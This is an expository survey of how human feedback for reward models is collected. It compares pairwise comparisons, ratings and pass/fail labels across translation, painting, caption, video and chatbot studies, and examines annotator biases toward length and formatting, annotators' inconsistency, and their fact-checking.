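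A comparison may be more accurate than a score, but it also carries less information: one of two answers, instead of a point on a scale. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, worked out how these two effects balance. They suppose that a collector has $d$ items and can afford $n$ answers. With ten clips and 90 answers, for example, each clip could receive nine scores, or each of the 45 pairs could receive two comparisons. The theorem concerns the average squared error in the estimated qualities, using the best possible method of estimation on the hardest possible set of items. For scores, this error is

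$$\frac{d\,\sigma_{\text{score}}^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{score}}$ is the standard deviation of the noise in one score. Each item receives $n/d$ scores, and averaging them divides the variance by that number. For comparisons, the error lies between two limits:

$$0.0008\,h\,\frac{d\,\sigma_{\text{comp}}^2}{n} \;\le\; \text{error} \;\le\; \frac{5}{h^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_{\text{comp}}^2}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{comp}}$ is the noise in one comparison. The number $h$ is at most 1/4, and it shrinks as the range of qualities grows relative to the noise, because comparisons with an obvious winner provide little information about the size of the gap.

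Both errors contain the factor $d/n$, so once $n$ is large enough, which form is better depends on the noise in each form and the range of qualities, not on the number of items or answers. This weakens the objection that there are too many pairs to compare, since adding items does not increase the error of comparisons relative to that of ratings.

The limits are too far apart to settle most real cases. Even when $h$ is 1/4, the theorem guarantees that comparisons win only if their noise is less than about a ninth of the noise in scores. Its assumptions matter too:

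- The noise is independent and follows a normal curve. A fixed offset breaks this assumption, because it affects all of an annotator's scores in the same direction and does not average out over them.
- The collector scores every item equally often, or compares every pair equally often.
- Only differences in quality count. The true qualities add up to zero by definition, so scores get no credit for showing that every item is bad.

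Shah and colleagues advise trying both forms on some items with known answers and measuring the noise. Their own data fit this advice reasonably well. When they estimated distances between cities from five workers' answers, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For spelling mistakes, where the two forms had been almost equally noisy, the error was 0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with scores. Comparisons gave the more accurate order in both tasks. In later experiments, the same people compared and rated the same AI outputs, which is a more direct test for RLHF.

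### Variants of comparison

Allowing ties spares annotators from guessing on close pairs. But each annotator then has to decide how small a difference counts as a tie, so annotators can differ in how they use the tie option, much as they do with a rating scale. Some of Zhao's experts never declared a tie, while others declared one for up to 25.7% of pairs, and those who used more ties tended to agree less with the group. The developer also has to choose how the training loss treats ties.

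Many projects ask annotators how much better the preferred output is, using labels such as "slightly better" and "much better". These labels help to identify close pairs, but annotators need to agree on what they mean. The instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) define "better" as a difference of 1 or 2 points in helpfulness and "much better" as a difference of at least 2, so a 2-point difference fits both. These definitions also rely on the kind of numerical scale that comparisons were supposed to avoid. The weaker labels are less reliable. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators were especially biased towards one position on the screen when they called a response "slightly better".

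Developers often discard the strength of a preference and keep only the winner. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta required a larger gap between the two rewards when the preference was stronger for its Llama 2 language model, but dropped this for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing benefits. This method requires converting verbal labels into numbers. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) spaces the labels equally by default, although annotators may not see the steps as equal. Developers can also infer strength from how many annotators agree. In *ResponseRank* (2025), doing so raised a reward model's score on a standard test by 3 points, while using response times did not help.

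A slider lets annotators show the strength of a preference more finely. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) had people compare two videos of a robot serving a drink and move a slider towards the one they preferred. Their model assumes the slider's distance from the middle is proportional to the difference in reward, until it reaches the end. If someone's limit is a difference of 7, they move the slider all the way for 7 or more and halfway for 3.5. Without noise, a slider position gives the size of the difference relative to that person's limit, whereas a plain choice shows only that one reward is at least as high as the other. The model estimates each person's limit because people use sliders differently.

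In two studies, with 18 and 14 participants, rewards learned from ten slider answers predicted further answers better than rewards learned from ten choices that allowed "About Equal". The main analysis tested these predictions on slider answers, which may have favoured the slider. Participants found choosing slightly easier, and there was no significant difference in how much they liked the robot's final behaviour. People were also much less precise than the simulations had assumed, so the researchers had to raise the noise setting from 0.1 to 0.35, on a slider running from −1 to 1.

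Ranking four outputs gives an answer for all six pairs, but these answers are not independent, because an annotator who misreads one output may get three of them wrong. Shah and colleagues cite advice to show people no more than about seven options. For the simpler task of picking the best option, they found that adding options changes the error only by a constant factor and also makes the choice noisier.

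In best-and-worst choice, the annotator picks only the best and worst items in a set. With four items, this gives the order of five of the six pairs, leaving only the middle two unordered. An item's score is the percentage of times people chose it as best minus the percentage of times they chose it as worst. Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected about 64,000 best-and-worst answers and the same number of ratings for 3,207 words and phrases. The split-half correlation between rankings was 0.98 for best-and-worst choices and 0.95 for ratings. For positive phrases containing a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", it was 0.79 for best-and-worst choices and 0.17 for ratings.

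Best-and-worst choice also needed only 30% as many answers to match the ratings' 0.95. However, annotators had to read four terms and make two choices for each answer, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure that effort. Four short phrases are easy to see at once and remember, but four video clips or long answers may not be.

### Variants of rating

The main choice with ratings is how many points the scale should have. Kiritchenko and Mohammad note that annotators may want to place an item between two points on a coarse scale, while a fine scale can overwhelm them and make their answers less consistent.

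A pass/fail label reduces the scale to a single boundary. Annotators can label each output on its own and fail every one if none is good enough, which a comparison does not allow. But two outputs on the same side get the same label, however different they are. Annotators may also put the boundary in different places. With the offsets and noise from the earlier example, about 30% of annotators would fail a clip whose quality is 0.5 points above the intended boundary. A concrete criterion should reduce this disagreement, because annotators are more likely to agree on whether a clip ends with a finished bowline than on whether it is "good enough".

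## Comparison and rating tested side by side on text, images and video

Shah and colleagues had crowd workers judge the areas of circles, which is very different from judging what an AI system produces. Other researchers have had people both rate and compare the same translations, chatbot answers, paintings, captions and generated videos. People agreed more when comparing paintings and captions than when rating them, but with videos they agreed more on pass/fail labels than on comparisons. On text, agreement was nearly the same for both forms.

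To compare agreement fairly, researchers often convert ratings into comparisons, much as Shah and colleagues did, and count equal scores as ties. The conversion is imperfect because someone who gave two clips a 4 might still have picked one if asked to choose.

### Text

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) studied both how annotators gave each form of feedback and how a model learned from it. They took 400 German sentences from TED talks and had two systems translate each one into English. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations from 1 to 5. Fourteen students compared the 400 pairs and could answer "no preference". None of the students saw a human translation, and a quarter of the items appeared twice.

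| Measure | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between students (alpha) | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, with standardised ratings | 0.28 | – |
| The same, without inconsistent students | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| The same, without the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Students' agreement with their own earlier answers (alpha) | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Ease, from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy) | 4.8 | 5.7 |
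| Gain in BLEU after training | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The figures of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons do not clearly show that ratings are more reliable, because they come from the eight most consistent raters and five of the people who compared, with a stricter cut-off for the second group. The difference in how consistently students repeated their own answers was not statistically significant. Kreutzer and colleagues also used a different distance in alpha for each form, so small gaps between the columns mean little.

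Students who rated translations found it hard to weigh one kind of error against another, or to score a long sentence with a single serious mistake. Students who compared translations had trouble when the two were similar or equally bad, even though the researchers had picked pairs with a large gap in an automatic quality score. This suggests that the students did not always see the gap.

For the last row of the table, the researchers fitted one reward model to the standardised ratings by regression and another to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model. They then trained a translation system with each reward model. BLEU, an automatic score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons.

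Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that ratings are easier to learn from and link this to their reliability, but their own results give reason to doubt the link. When they replaced the students' answers with ones calculated from an automatic score, which is free of careless errors, BLEU reached 28.2 with ratings and 27.8 with comparisons, almost the same gap as with the students' answers. Dropping the inconsistent raters raised agreement a great deal, yet the trained system still reached only 28.1. With so few items, ratings may instead have worked better because they supplied more training examples, 800 scores for the regression model against 400 pairs for the Bradley–Terry model. The students' answers were also a minor part of the training data, since about four in five training batches came from a separate set of 90,000 translations with automatic scores.

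Reliability results were similar for professional translators. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three translators judge each document in three ways. The translators marked and classified errors in one translation at a time, did the same with two translations side by side, or only chose the better of two. Marking errors produces a score for each translation, though not on a rating scale, and the researchers converted these scores into a preference or a tie.

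Translators agreed only slightly more when they chose between two translations than when they marked errors in one at a time. Alpha was 0.24 for choosing and 0.22 for marking in Chinese to English, and 0.24 and 0.23 in English to German. Song and colleagues estimate that choosing costs about a third less. The pairs came from systems of similar quality, which made choosing harder. The Chinese-to-English figures leave out one translator who marked far more errors than the others.

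Agreement was highest when translators marked errors in two translations side by side, with an alpha of 0.25 for Chinese to English and 0.36 for English to German. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared a mistake, translators marked the same words in both 68% of the time if they saw the two together, and 27% if they saw them separately. Part of the benefit credited to comparison may therefore come from seeing both outputs together, regardless of what the annotator is asked to do with them.

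High agreement within each form would still leave open whether the two forms produce the same preferences. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this with 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowd workers rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared them in pairs. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined the answers of three. After converting the ratings, they found that the two forms gave different results for 59% of the pairs. (The paper's text gives 58% for people and 59.4% for an AI annotator, but its tables show the two figures the other way round.)

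The 59% includes every case in which only one of the forms produced a tie:

| Result for the pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both forms gave the same winner | 27.3% |
| Both forms gave a tie | 13.3% |
| One form gave a winner, the other a tie | 45.0% |
| The forms gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

Outright reversals were thus fairly rare, but the two forms did not match well. They matched on 41% of the pairs, compared with about 33% expected by chance given how often each answer occurred.

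Much of this mismatch may be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often one worker's comparison matched the majority of three other workers' comparisons, counting half a match when only one of the two was a tie, and the average was 62.7%. By the same rule, ratings and comparisons match about 63% of the time (40.6% full matches, plus half of the 45.0% where only one was a tie). Changing the form of feedback therefore seems to have made little more difference than changing the person. The form probably has some effect, because the ratings and comparisons each came from a group of three, and two such groups should match better than one worker and a group of three. But the effect is probably much smaller than the 59% mismatch suggests.

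Bansal and colleagues found that two answers tended to have closer ratings when ratings and comparisons picked opposite winners than when they picked the same one. They also asked workers to explain some of the mismatches. In one case, the people comparing preferred a dense answer because the other seemed dull, while the people rating marked it down for being dense and not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with higher ratings for denser answers, so the explanations do not show a consistent difference in what people look for.

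Which reward model looked better also depended on whether people compared or rated the answers. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and one on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo because they had too few from people. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers to a prompt, and people judged the chosen answers against those of a reference model. When people compared the answers, the win rate rose from 33.9% without a reward model to 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated the answers, the win rate rose by 5.0 points with the model trained on ratings and 4.3 points with the one trained on comparisons. A developer who trains and tests with the same form of feedback may therefore overestimate the improvement. Because the training labels came from an AI model, the experiment does not show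 which form of human feedback gives the better reward model.

### Images

Zhao and colleagues ran the most closely matched test, using Chinese paintings. Five experts for each of three kinds of painting judged the same 50 works for brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They rated all the paintings first, rested for two days, and then compared them. Agreement among the experts, measured by Kendall's W from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

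But each expert made 3,060 comparisons and only 250 ratings. Zhao and colleagues turned the comparisons into rankings with Elo scores, a method from chess in which an item gains points for each win, and more for beating a strong opponent. A painting's comparison rank for one quality was therefore based on about 24 comparisons by each expert, so random errors partly cancelled out. Its rating rank was based on a single score, and many paintings were tied.

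Comparisons still produced more agreement than ratings when both forms supplied one answer per pair, so their advantage does not come only from averaging more answers. To test this, the researchers converted each expert's ratings into outcomes for the 612 pairs that the expert had also compared. Fleiss' kappa was 0.373 for the comparisons and 0.306 for the converted ratings. All five experts agreed on 42% of pairs in the comparisons and 29% in the converted ratings. The comparisons had the higher kappa in 12 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

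The control equalises the number of outcomes but not the work, since comparing took the experts about 15 times as long as rating. A ranking from one expert's comparisons had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons, and took about 7.2 hours of expert time. A ranking from three experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings, and took about 1.4 hours. The second correlation would be expected to be higher, because three experts make up most of the panel. Even so, a collector with a fixed number of expert hours might get a more stable ranking by having more experts rate than by having fewer compare.

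The order of the tasks may also have favoured comparisons, since the experts already knew the paintings when they compared them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the two-day rest may not have removed this familiarity.

There is some evidence that the comparisons were also more accurate. The researchers sorted the paintings into high, medium and low quality based on a discussion with experts. They took one painting from each group and checked whether the rankings put the three in the right order. The rankings from comparisons did so 92% of the time and those from ratings 86%. However, the right order was itself based on expert opinion.

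Comparisons alone could not give Zhao and colleagues the scores they wanted. The experts never compared a landscape with a figure painting, so their choices contain no information about which is better, and comparisons cannot fix the absolute level of quality in any case. The researchers therefore used some of the ratings as anchors. For each kind of painting and each quality, they picked between three and six works that the experts had rated 2, 3 or 4 with little disagreement. They fitted a value $q$ for every painting to the comparisons while pulling the anchors towards their ratings, and converted the values to the five-point scale:

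$$\hat{s} = 1 + 4\,\sigma(aq + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model, and it keeps every score between 1 and 5. The researchers chose $a$ and $b$, which set the spread and position of the scale, to bring the anchors' scores close to their average ratings. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, a painting with a value of 0 would score 3.0 and one with a value of 1 would score 3.9.

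To see what the anchors contributed, the researchers fitted the values with both Elo scores and a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. The two methods ranked the paintings almost identically with or without anchors. Their scores differed by an average of 0.28 points without anchors and 0.16 with them. So the anchors made little difference to the order but helped to fix the scale. But both methods used the same anchors, so their agreement cannot show that the anchors were right.

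*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* reports a far smaller test, in which eight people answered three kinds of question, ten of each. They rated from 1 to 5 how well a caption fitted its image, chose which of two images had the better-fitting caption, and chose the better of two captions for one image.

A rating took 10.2 seconds on average, and each kind of comparison took 9.5. The researchers treat this as support for the claim that comparing is faster, but the difference comes from one participant who needed 18 seconds per rating. Without that person, all three averages are about 9 seconds. In a related study of paintings that the researchers cite, a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison 10. Zhao's experts were not consistently faster at either rating or comparing, so comparing does not seem to be much faster for paintings in general.

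When ratings were converted into comparisons, two people agreed on 85% of pairs on average. When people compared captions directly, agreement was 95% for captions on different images and 90% for captions on the same image. By the scores in an earlier dataset, the captions on different images were 2.6 points apart on average and those on the same image 1.2. The captions that people rated were 1.4 points apart on average, which is much closer to the same-image gap, so it is fairer to set 90% against 85%. That still favours comparing, but the 90% comes from only ten questions. If the eight people had split evenly on one pair where they were unanimous, the advantage would have disappeared.

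The same researchers trained one scoring model on about 10,000 ratings from the earlier dataset and another on the same number of comparisons. They tested how well each model ordered new captions using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. The model trained on ratings scored 0.81 and the one trained on comparisons scored 0.80. However, the researchers had calculated the comparisons from the ratings instead of asking people to choose between captions, so both sets of labels came from the same human judgements. A model can apparently learn an order about equally well from either kind of label, so the quality of people's answers matters more when choosing between them.

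### Video

The result was the opposite for video. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had five annotators compare generated videos and also label each one pass or fail. The pass/fail guidelines covered deformed people or objects, violations of physics and poor fit to the prompt. For example, an annotator might fail a video because a person's face melts or changes shape between frames.

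Annotators gave the same pass/fail label 77.3% of the time and the same comparison 54.7% of the time. Alpha was 0.49 for the labels and 0.35 for the comparisons. The raw percentages exaggerate the difference, because the two tasks had different levels of chance agreement. Lian and colleagues do not report these levels, but they follow from the formula for kappa when it is rearranged:

$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa}$$

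Fleiss' kappa was 0.4925 for the labels, so chance agreement was (0.7733 − 0.4925) / (1 − 0.4925), or 0.55. For comparisons, kappa was 0.3494 and chance agreement was 0.30. If chance agreement had been 0.55 for comparisons too, with the same kappa, annotators would have agreed about 71% of the time. The difference in chance agreement therefore accounts for roughly 16 of the 23 percentage points between the raw agreement rates.

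A chance agreement of 0.30 also means that the comparison task had at least four possible answers, because chance agreement under Fleiss' kappa is at least one half with two answers and one third with three. Annotators may, for instance, have had separate options for two good videos and two bad ones. Kappa corrects for the lower chance agreement, but not for one task requiring finer distinctions than the other. Two annotators could both rate two videos as failures and still disagree about which was worse.

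The test was probably small. When alpha treats all disagreements as equally bad and every annotator judges every item, it differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a correction for the total number of answers, $N$:

$$1 - \alpha = (1 - \kappa)\,\frac{N - 1}{N}$$

The reported alphas, 0.4939 and 0.3516, are so close to the kappas that $N$ must have been a few hundred. With five annotators, that means about 70 to 80 videos and about 60 pairs. The difference in reliability could easily be larger or smaller in another sample of this size.

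A good result for pass/fail labels does not imply a good result for ratings on a longer scale. Lian and colleagues cite VideoScore, an earlier video collection whose annotators used a scale with several levels, where Fleiss' kappa was below 0.1 in one trial. They attribute this low agreement to unclear boundaries between neighbouring scores. A pass/fail label has only one boundary, and the guidelines described the faults that should make a video fail.

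Pass/fail labels also let Lian and colleagues pair passed videos with failed ones even when the videos came from different prompts. They labelled 250,000 videos and fitted the reward with a modified Bradley–Terry loss. A reward model trained on such pairs was about as accurate as one trained on pairs from the same prompt, so a prompt with only one video was still useful. But both of their tests of the pairing method used pass/fail labels, so they do not show whether direct comparisons by the same annotators would have produced a worse reward.

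### Why the winner might change

The experiments differ in much more than the medium:

| What people judged | Gap between paired items | Criterion | Alternative to comparison | Higher agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations (students) | Large, by an automatic score | Overall quality | Rating from 1 to 5 | Nearly equal |
| Translations (professionals) | Small, by an automatic score | Overall quality | Marking errors | Comparison, slightly |
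| Paintings | Mixed | Five named qualities | Rating from 1 to 5 | Comparison |
| Captions | Large or moderate | Fit to the image | Rating from 1 to 5 | Comparison |
| Videos | Not reported | Listed faults | Pass/fail label | Pass/fail label |

Lian and colleagues prefer the explanation that two videos made from the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators have to guess or disagree about whether to call a tie. The students' translations offer some support. Dropping the most disputed items raised agreement on comparisons from 0.24 to 0.35, but only from 0.28 to 0.32 on standardised ratings. Part of any such rise is automatic, since removing disputed items must improve agreement. Similar quality cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhao's experts compared half of all possible pairs, including many close ones, and still agreed more than when they rated.

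The clarity of the criterion probably also matters. In the painting study, comparison helped most for overall quality and artistic conception, and least for colour. Experts may agree that one landscape is more evocative than another without agreeing on how evocative a 4 should be. Annotators checking for a concrete fault, such as a melting face, do not need to agree on a threshold. If this explanation is right, pass/fail labels outperformed comparison on video because of the written guidelines, and might have done worse than comparison if Lian and colleagues had asked whether each video was appealing.

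A third possibility is the effort of viewing, since comparing two videos relies more on memory than comparing two paintings side by side. Length may also matter in text. Song and colleagues found that translators judging two translations side by side agreed most on the shortest passages. They suggest that weighing several aspects of two translations at once raises mental load, which may let longer passages influence the translators' judgements. They did not measure this load, and Lian and colleagues did not report time or effort for their two tasks.

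These studies cannot separate the three causes, because the gap between items, the criterion and the amount to view all changed from one study to the next, as did the annotators and the answer options. The caption study included both large and small gaps, but its large-gap pairs had two images to look at and the others had one. A better test would keep to one medium and one group of annotators. They could rate, pass or fail, and compare the same videos, once for a listed fault and once for general appeal. The test would include short and long clips, and pairs with small and large gaps. If pass/fail labels still did better for general appeal, the written criterion could not be the main reason for their advantage.

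## Collecting judgements of text

A false sentence in a long answer looks like the true ones around it, so an annotator has to read it, doubt it and check it, whereas someone watching a video will usually notice a melting face without looking for it. Reading also takes a long time. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked AI-written research reports in sets of three. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes, which cost about $25 at the average pay of $31 an hour.

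### One pair, step by step

Suppose a user asks how to tie up a dinghy overnight with a bowline. Answer A is 400 words long, with headings, bold text and a confident tone. Its steps are right, but near the end it claims that a bowline cannot come loose even when the rope goes slack. Answer B gives the same steps in 250 words of plain paragraphs and correctly warns that a slack bowline can work loose. B is the better answer, because a user who trusts A could lose the boat.

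The annotator first reads both answers, or parts of them. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where the public compares chatbots, warns that some voters may not read both answers carefully and cites evidence that the opening of an answer has an outsized influence. Someone who skims A may never reach the false claim, and smooth wording may also make it easier to miss. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which estimated where annotators looked as they read, gives an example in which they focused on one oddly worded phrase.

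Next the annotator has to decide what to check, and the judgement is most likely to fail at this step. The claim looks plausible, and tying the knot would not expose the error, because a bowline holds well while the rope is tight.

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how often people catch errors like this. They had an AI model write pairs of long factual answers, planted errors in one answer of each pair, and asked three non-expert annotators which was better. The annotators called 18% of the pairs ties. They picked the answer without planted errors in 76.8% of the remaining pairs, or about 63% of all pairs, and the answer with planted errors in about 19% of all pairs. Some of the choices in that 19% may be defensible, because the model could have made mistakes of its own in the other answer.

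The annotator then weighs the criteria against each other. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, correctness and completeness come before clarity, and annotators should prefer answers that good formatting makes easier to read. An annotator who missed the false claim will judge A and B equally correct and choose A because it is clearer. A stricter rule about correctness would not have helped, because the annotator followed the guidelines exactly.

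Finally, the annotator records that A is better. The reward model receives no reason for the choice, and a policy trained on many such choices can learn to write convincing answers instead of correct ones.

### Length, formatting and confidence

The largest recent evidence on presentation comes from the French site. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 chatbots. They extended the Bradley–Terry model so that the chance of winning depended on which chatbots had answered and on how the two answers differed in length, formatting and language. Between two otherwise evenly matched answers, their estimates imply that a lead of one standard deviation would give these chances of winning:

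| The answer has more | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Length | 52.0% |
| Bold text | 52.6% |
| Varied vocabulary | 53.9% |

These effects are small for a single vote, but adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the chatbots at least ten places in the ranking. It is unclear whether the adjusted ranking is better. It did not match outside tests of ability more convincingly, and Zilinskas and colleagues point out that a longer answer may also be more complete. The same problem affects *PRIMEAPE* (2026), in which people chose the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons.

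An experiment that changes the length gives better evidence. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 lawyers judge legal documents that an AI model had written to three levels of quality. The better documents were usually longer, so for 300 further comparisons the researchers rewrote the weaker document to reverse which one was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better documents was associated with length. The estimate assumes that being longer helps a good document as much as being shorter hurts it. Even experienced professionals may therefore use length as a shortcut, although in law a thorough document often has to be long.

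There is less evidence on formatting alone. In a check for *Judging the Judges* (2026), two annotators chose the formatted version of an answer 57% of the time across 30 pairs, which is too few to tell whether they had a preference. Collectors can avoid any effect of formatting by removing it. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this on a site where researchers compare AI answers to scientific questions. Length influenced votes there about half as much as on the general site Chatbot Arena, but the voters were also more expert, so the plain text may not be the reason.

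A confidence indicator can affect judgements of truth, as assertive wording can. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people chatbot answers with a confidence indicator, with sources or with neither (*When Should I Trust This?*). The indicator and the sources each slightly changed people's impressions of the chatbot, but only until they learned whether the answer was correct. In a separate interview, one person took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so they wouldn't need to.

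### How stable the judgements are

Agreement on text varies widely, even among experts:

| Study | What people judged | Possible answers | Agreement with others | Agreement with own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Zhang and colleagues | Scientific answers with citations | A, B, tie, both bad | 82% | 94% |
| Yang and colleagues | Legal documents | A, B | 66% | – |
| Hwang and colleagues | Long research reports | A, B, tie | 55% | – |
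| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Answers to the annotator's own questions | Five, from "A much better" to "B much better" | – | 68% |

The studies counted agreement differently. The lawyers' figure is how often one lawyer agreed with the majority of the others about which level of quality was better, and the lawyers generally saw different versions of the documents. Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement when one person chose a tie and another chose a winner. They report that giving these cases half credit raises agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%, but giving every disagreement half credit would raise it only to 77.5%, so the higher figure must come from some other calculation. They also found that people agreed much more when the reports came from three systems of clearly different quality.

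The 94% came from trained researchers who judged the same answers again after at least two weeks. The 68% is the three-day repeat rate from the October 2026 study of ten people. They compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, and one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about them.

The repeat rates for "much better" (73.9%) and "slightly better" (58.6%) come from only 46 and 29 cases, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers' reward model predicted 72.8% of the "much better" choices. If people's slips are independent, a repeat rate of 73.9% means that they give their settled preference about 85% of the time, so even a perfect model of those preferences could not predict much more than 85% of their choices.

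### Four kinds of answer

An annotator may give an unstable answer by mistake, or because they never had a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of answer and proposes a test for each. Its examples come from PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Both datasets use 100-point scales.

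| Kind of answer | What the annotator does | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having an opinion | Repeat the item later and see whether the answer changes | One person gave the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the item without changing its meaning | One person rated two similar requests for dangerous reactor instructions 100 and 0 |
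| Measurement artefact | Misreads the item or misunderstands the task | Reverse the order of the options | One person gave a reply that only repeated the user's words 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | Reports a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | Check that the answer survives the other tests and fits the person's answers to related items | One person scored a chatbot's agreement with a political statement 63 and 85 |

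The tests matter because each kind of problem needs a different remedy. A collector might drop non-attitudes, improve the question when people construct their preferences as they answer, and repair the task when people misunderstand it. Adding annotators would not reliably fix any of these problems.

The repeated tests cannot detect annotators who understand the criterion differently but apply it consistently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting and a third practical. To find these differences, a collector has to interview annotators or compare patterns of answers between groups.

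Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They sorted the cases by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges predictably became non-attitudes. But the people who scored these exchanges may have been reacting to the rest of the conversation. The counts also do not show how common non-attitudes are overall, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent cases.

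PluriHarms identified seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of them to be equivalent in meaning. People's ratings of the equivalent prompts were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One of the three pairs is debatable, because it matches a question about the degrees that Goldman Sachs executives usually hold with one about where the bank's chief executive studied.

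Inconsistency also affected the overall verdicts. On average, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did, and removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of annotators therefore matters a great deal, but the new labels are not necessarily better. If someone rates nearly everything close to 100, their ratings of the same prompt can hardly differ by 15 points, so the measure may favour people who use the top of the scale. Removing people at random would presumably flip some close majorities too. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators improves a reward model.

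### Asking about each criterion separately

A single overall choice doesn't show what people disagree about. Hwang and colleagues had experts judge reports overall and on relevance, coverage and citation quality. One expert's overall rankings followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage most closely, while another's depended more on citations. An automatic coverage score matched the experts' overall rankings only 25.0% of the time, but their judgements of coverage 58.3% of the time. The extra questions roughly doubled the time experts took to judge three reports, to 90 minutes.

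Separate questions also show which criteria are unclear. Annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* agreed much more about form than about meaning, a difference that a single question about overall similarity would have hidden. For *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three people gave pass/fail labels on a checklist. Their overall kappa was 0.62, but agreement was weak on some questions about style.

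A long checklist can still measure quality badly. The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues also scored documents against detailed criteria that legal experts had written for each task. These scores put two documents in the intended order 54.2% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 66.9% for direct comparisons. Scoring one document took a median of 4.7 minutes, while comparing two took 1.9. Documents of different quality got the same score on a given criterion about three-quarters of the time. Comparisons may have done better partly because they let lawyers reward length, and the criteria may not have covered the qualities the researchers varied. For most collections, it seems sensible to ask separately about faults that annotators can check, such as false claims, and to use one overall comparison for the rest.

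### Time, sources and expertise

A separate question about facts helps only if annotators can answer it. Hwang and colleagues had their experts pick five to eight central claims in each report and compare them with the cited evidence. For the dinghy answers, a collector could ask annotators to look up every claim about safety. If a correct answer exists, the collector can show it to them. Annotators for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) saw a reference answer beside each pair of answers and could consider length and formatting only if the pair was otherwise tied.

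Most direct evidence on search tools comes from AI annotators. Findeis and colleagues gave AI models a tool that splits an answer into individual claims and searches the web for each. With a simple prompt, the tool raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the planted errors from 63% to 81%. With a more detailed prompt, it raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%. Human annotators might benefit more or less, and they need different tools for different texts. For example, someone who cannot read a piece of code may judge it by its style, so they need a way to run it and see whether it works.

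Sources can mislead annotators who do not open them. Warren and colleagues found that people considered sources crucial but complained about the effort of checking them, and they cite work in which people often ignored the links. Annotators who check carefully can still disagree. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), some annotators accepted a claim about the pharaoh Ramesses III because he had defended Egypt, while others thought it overstated the country's stability. The paper also found that longer answers contained more factual errors, so they may need more checking even though they look more thorough.

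Experts can recognise errors that other readers would have to look up. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts found wrong mathematical symbols in otherwise broadly accurate explanations. Expertise also seems to change which answers people prefer. On the site run by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, researchers favoured answers whose citations supported the claims and marked down those whose citations were irrelevant or contradictory. Users of Search Arena, a site for the general public, rewarded supporting and irrelevant citations almost equally.

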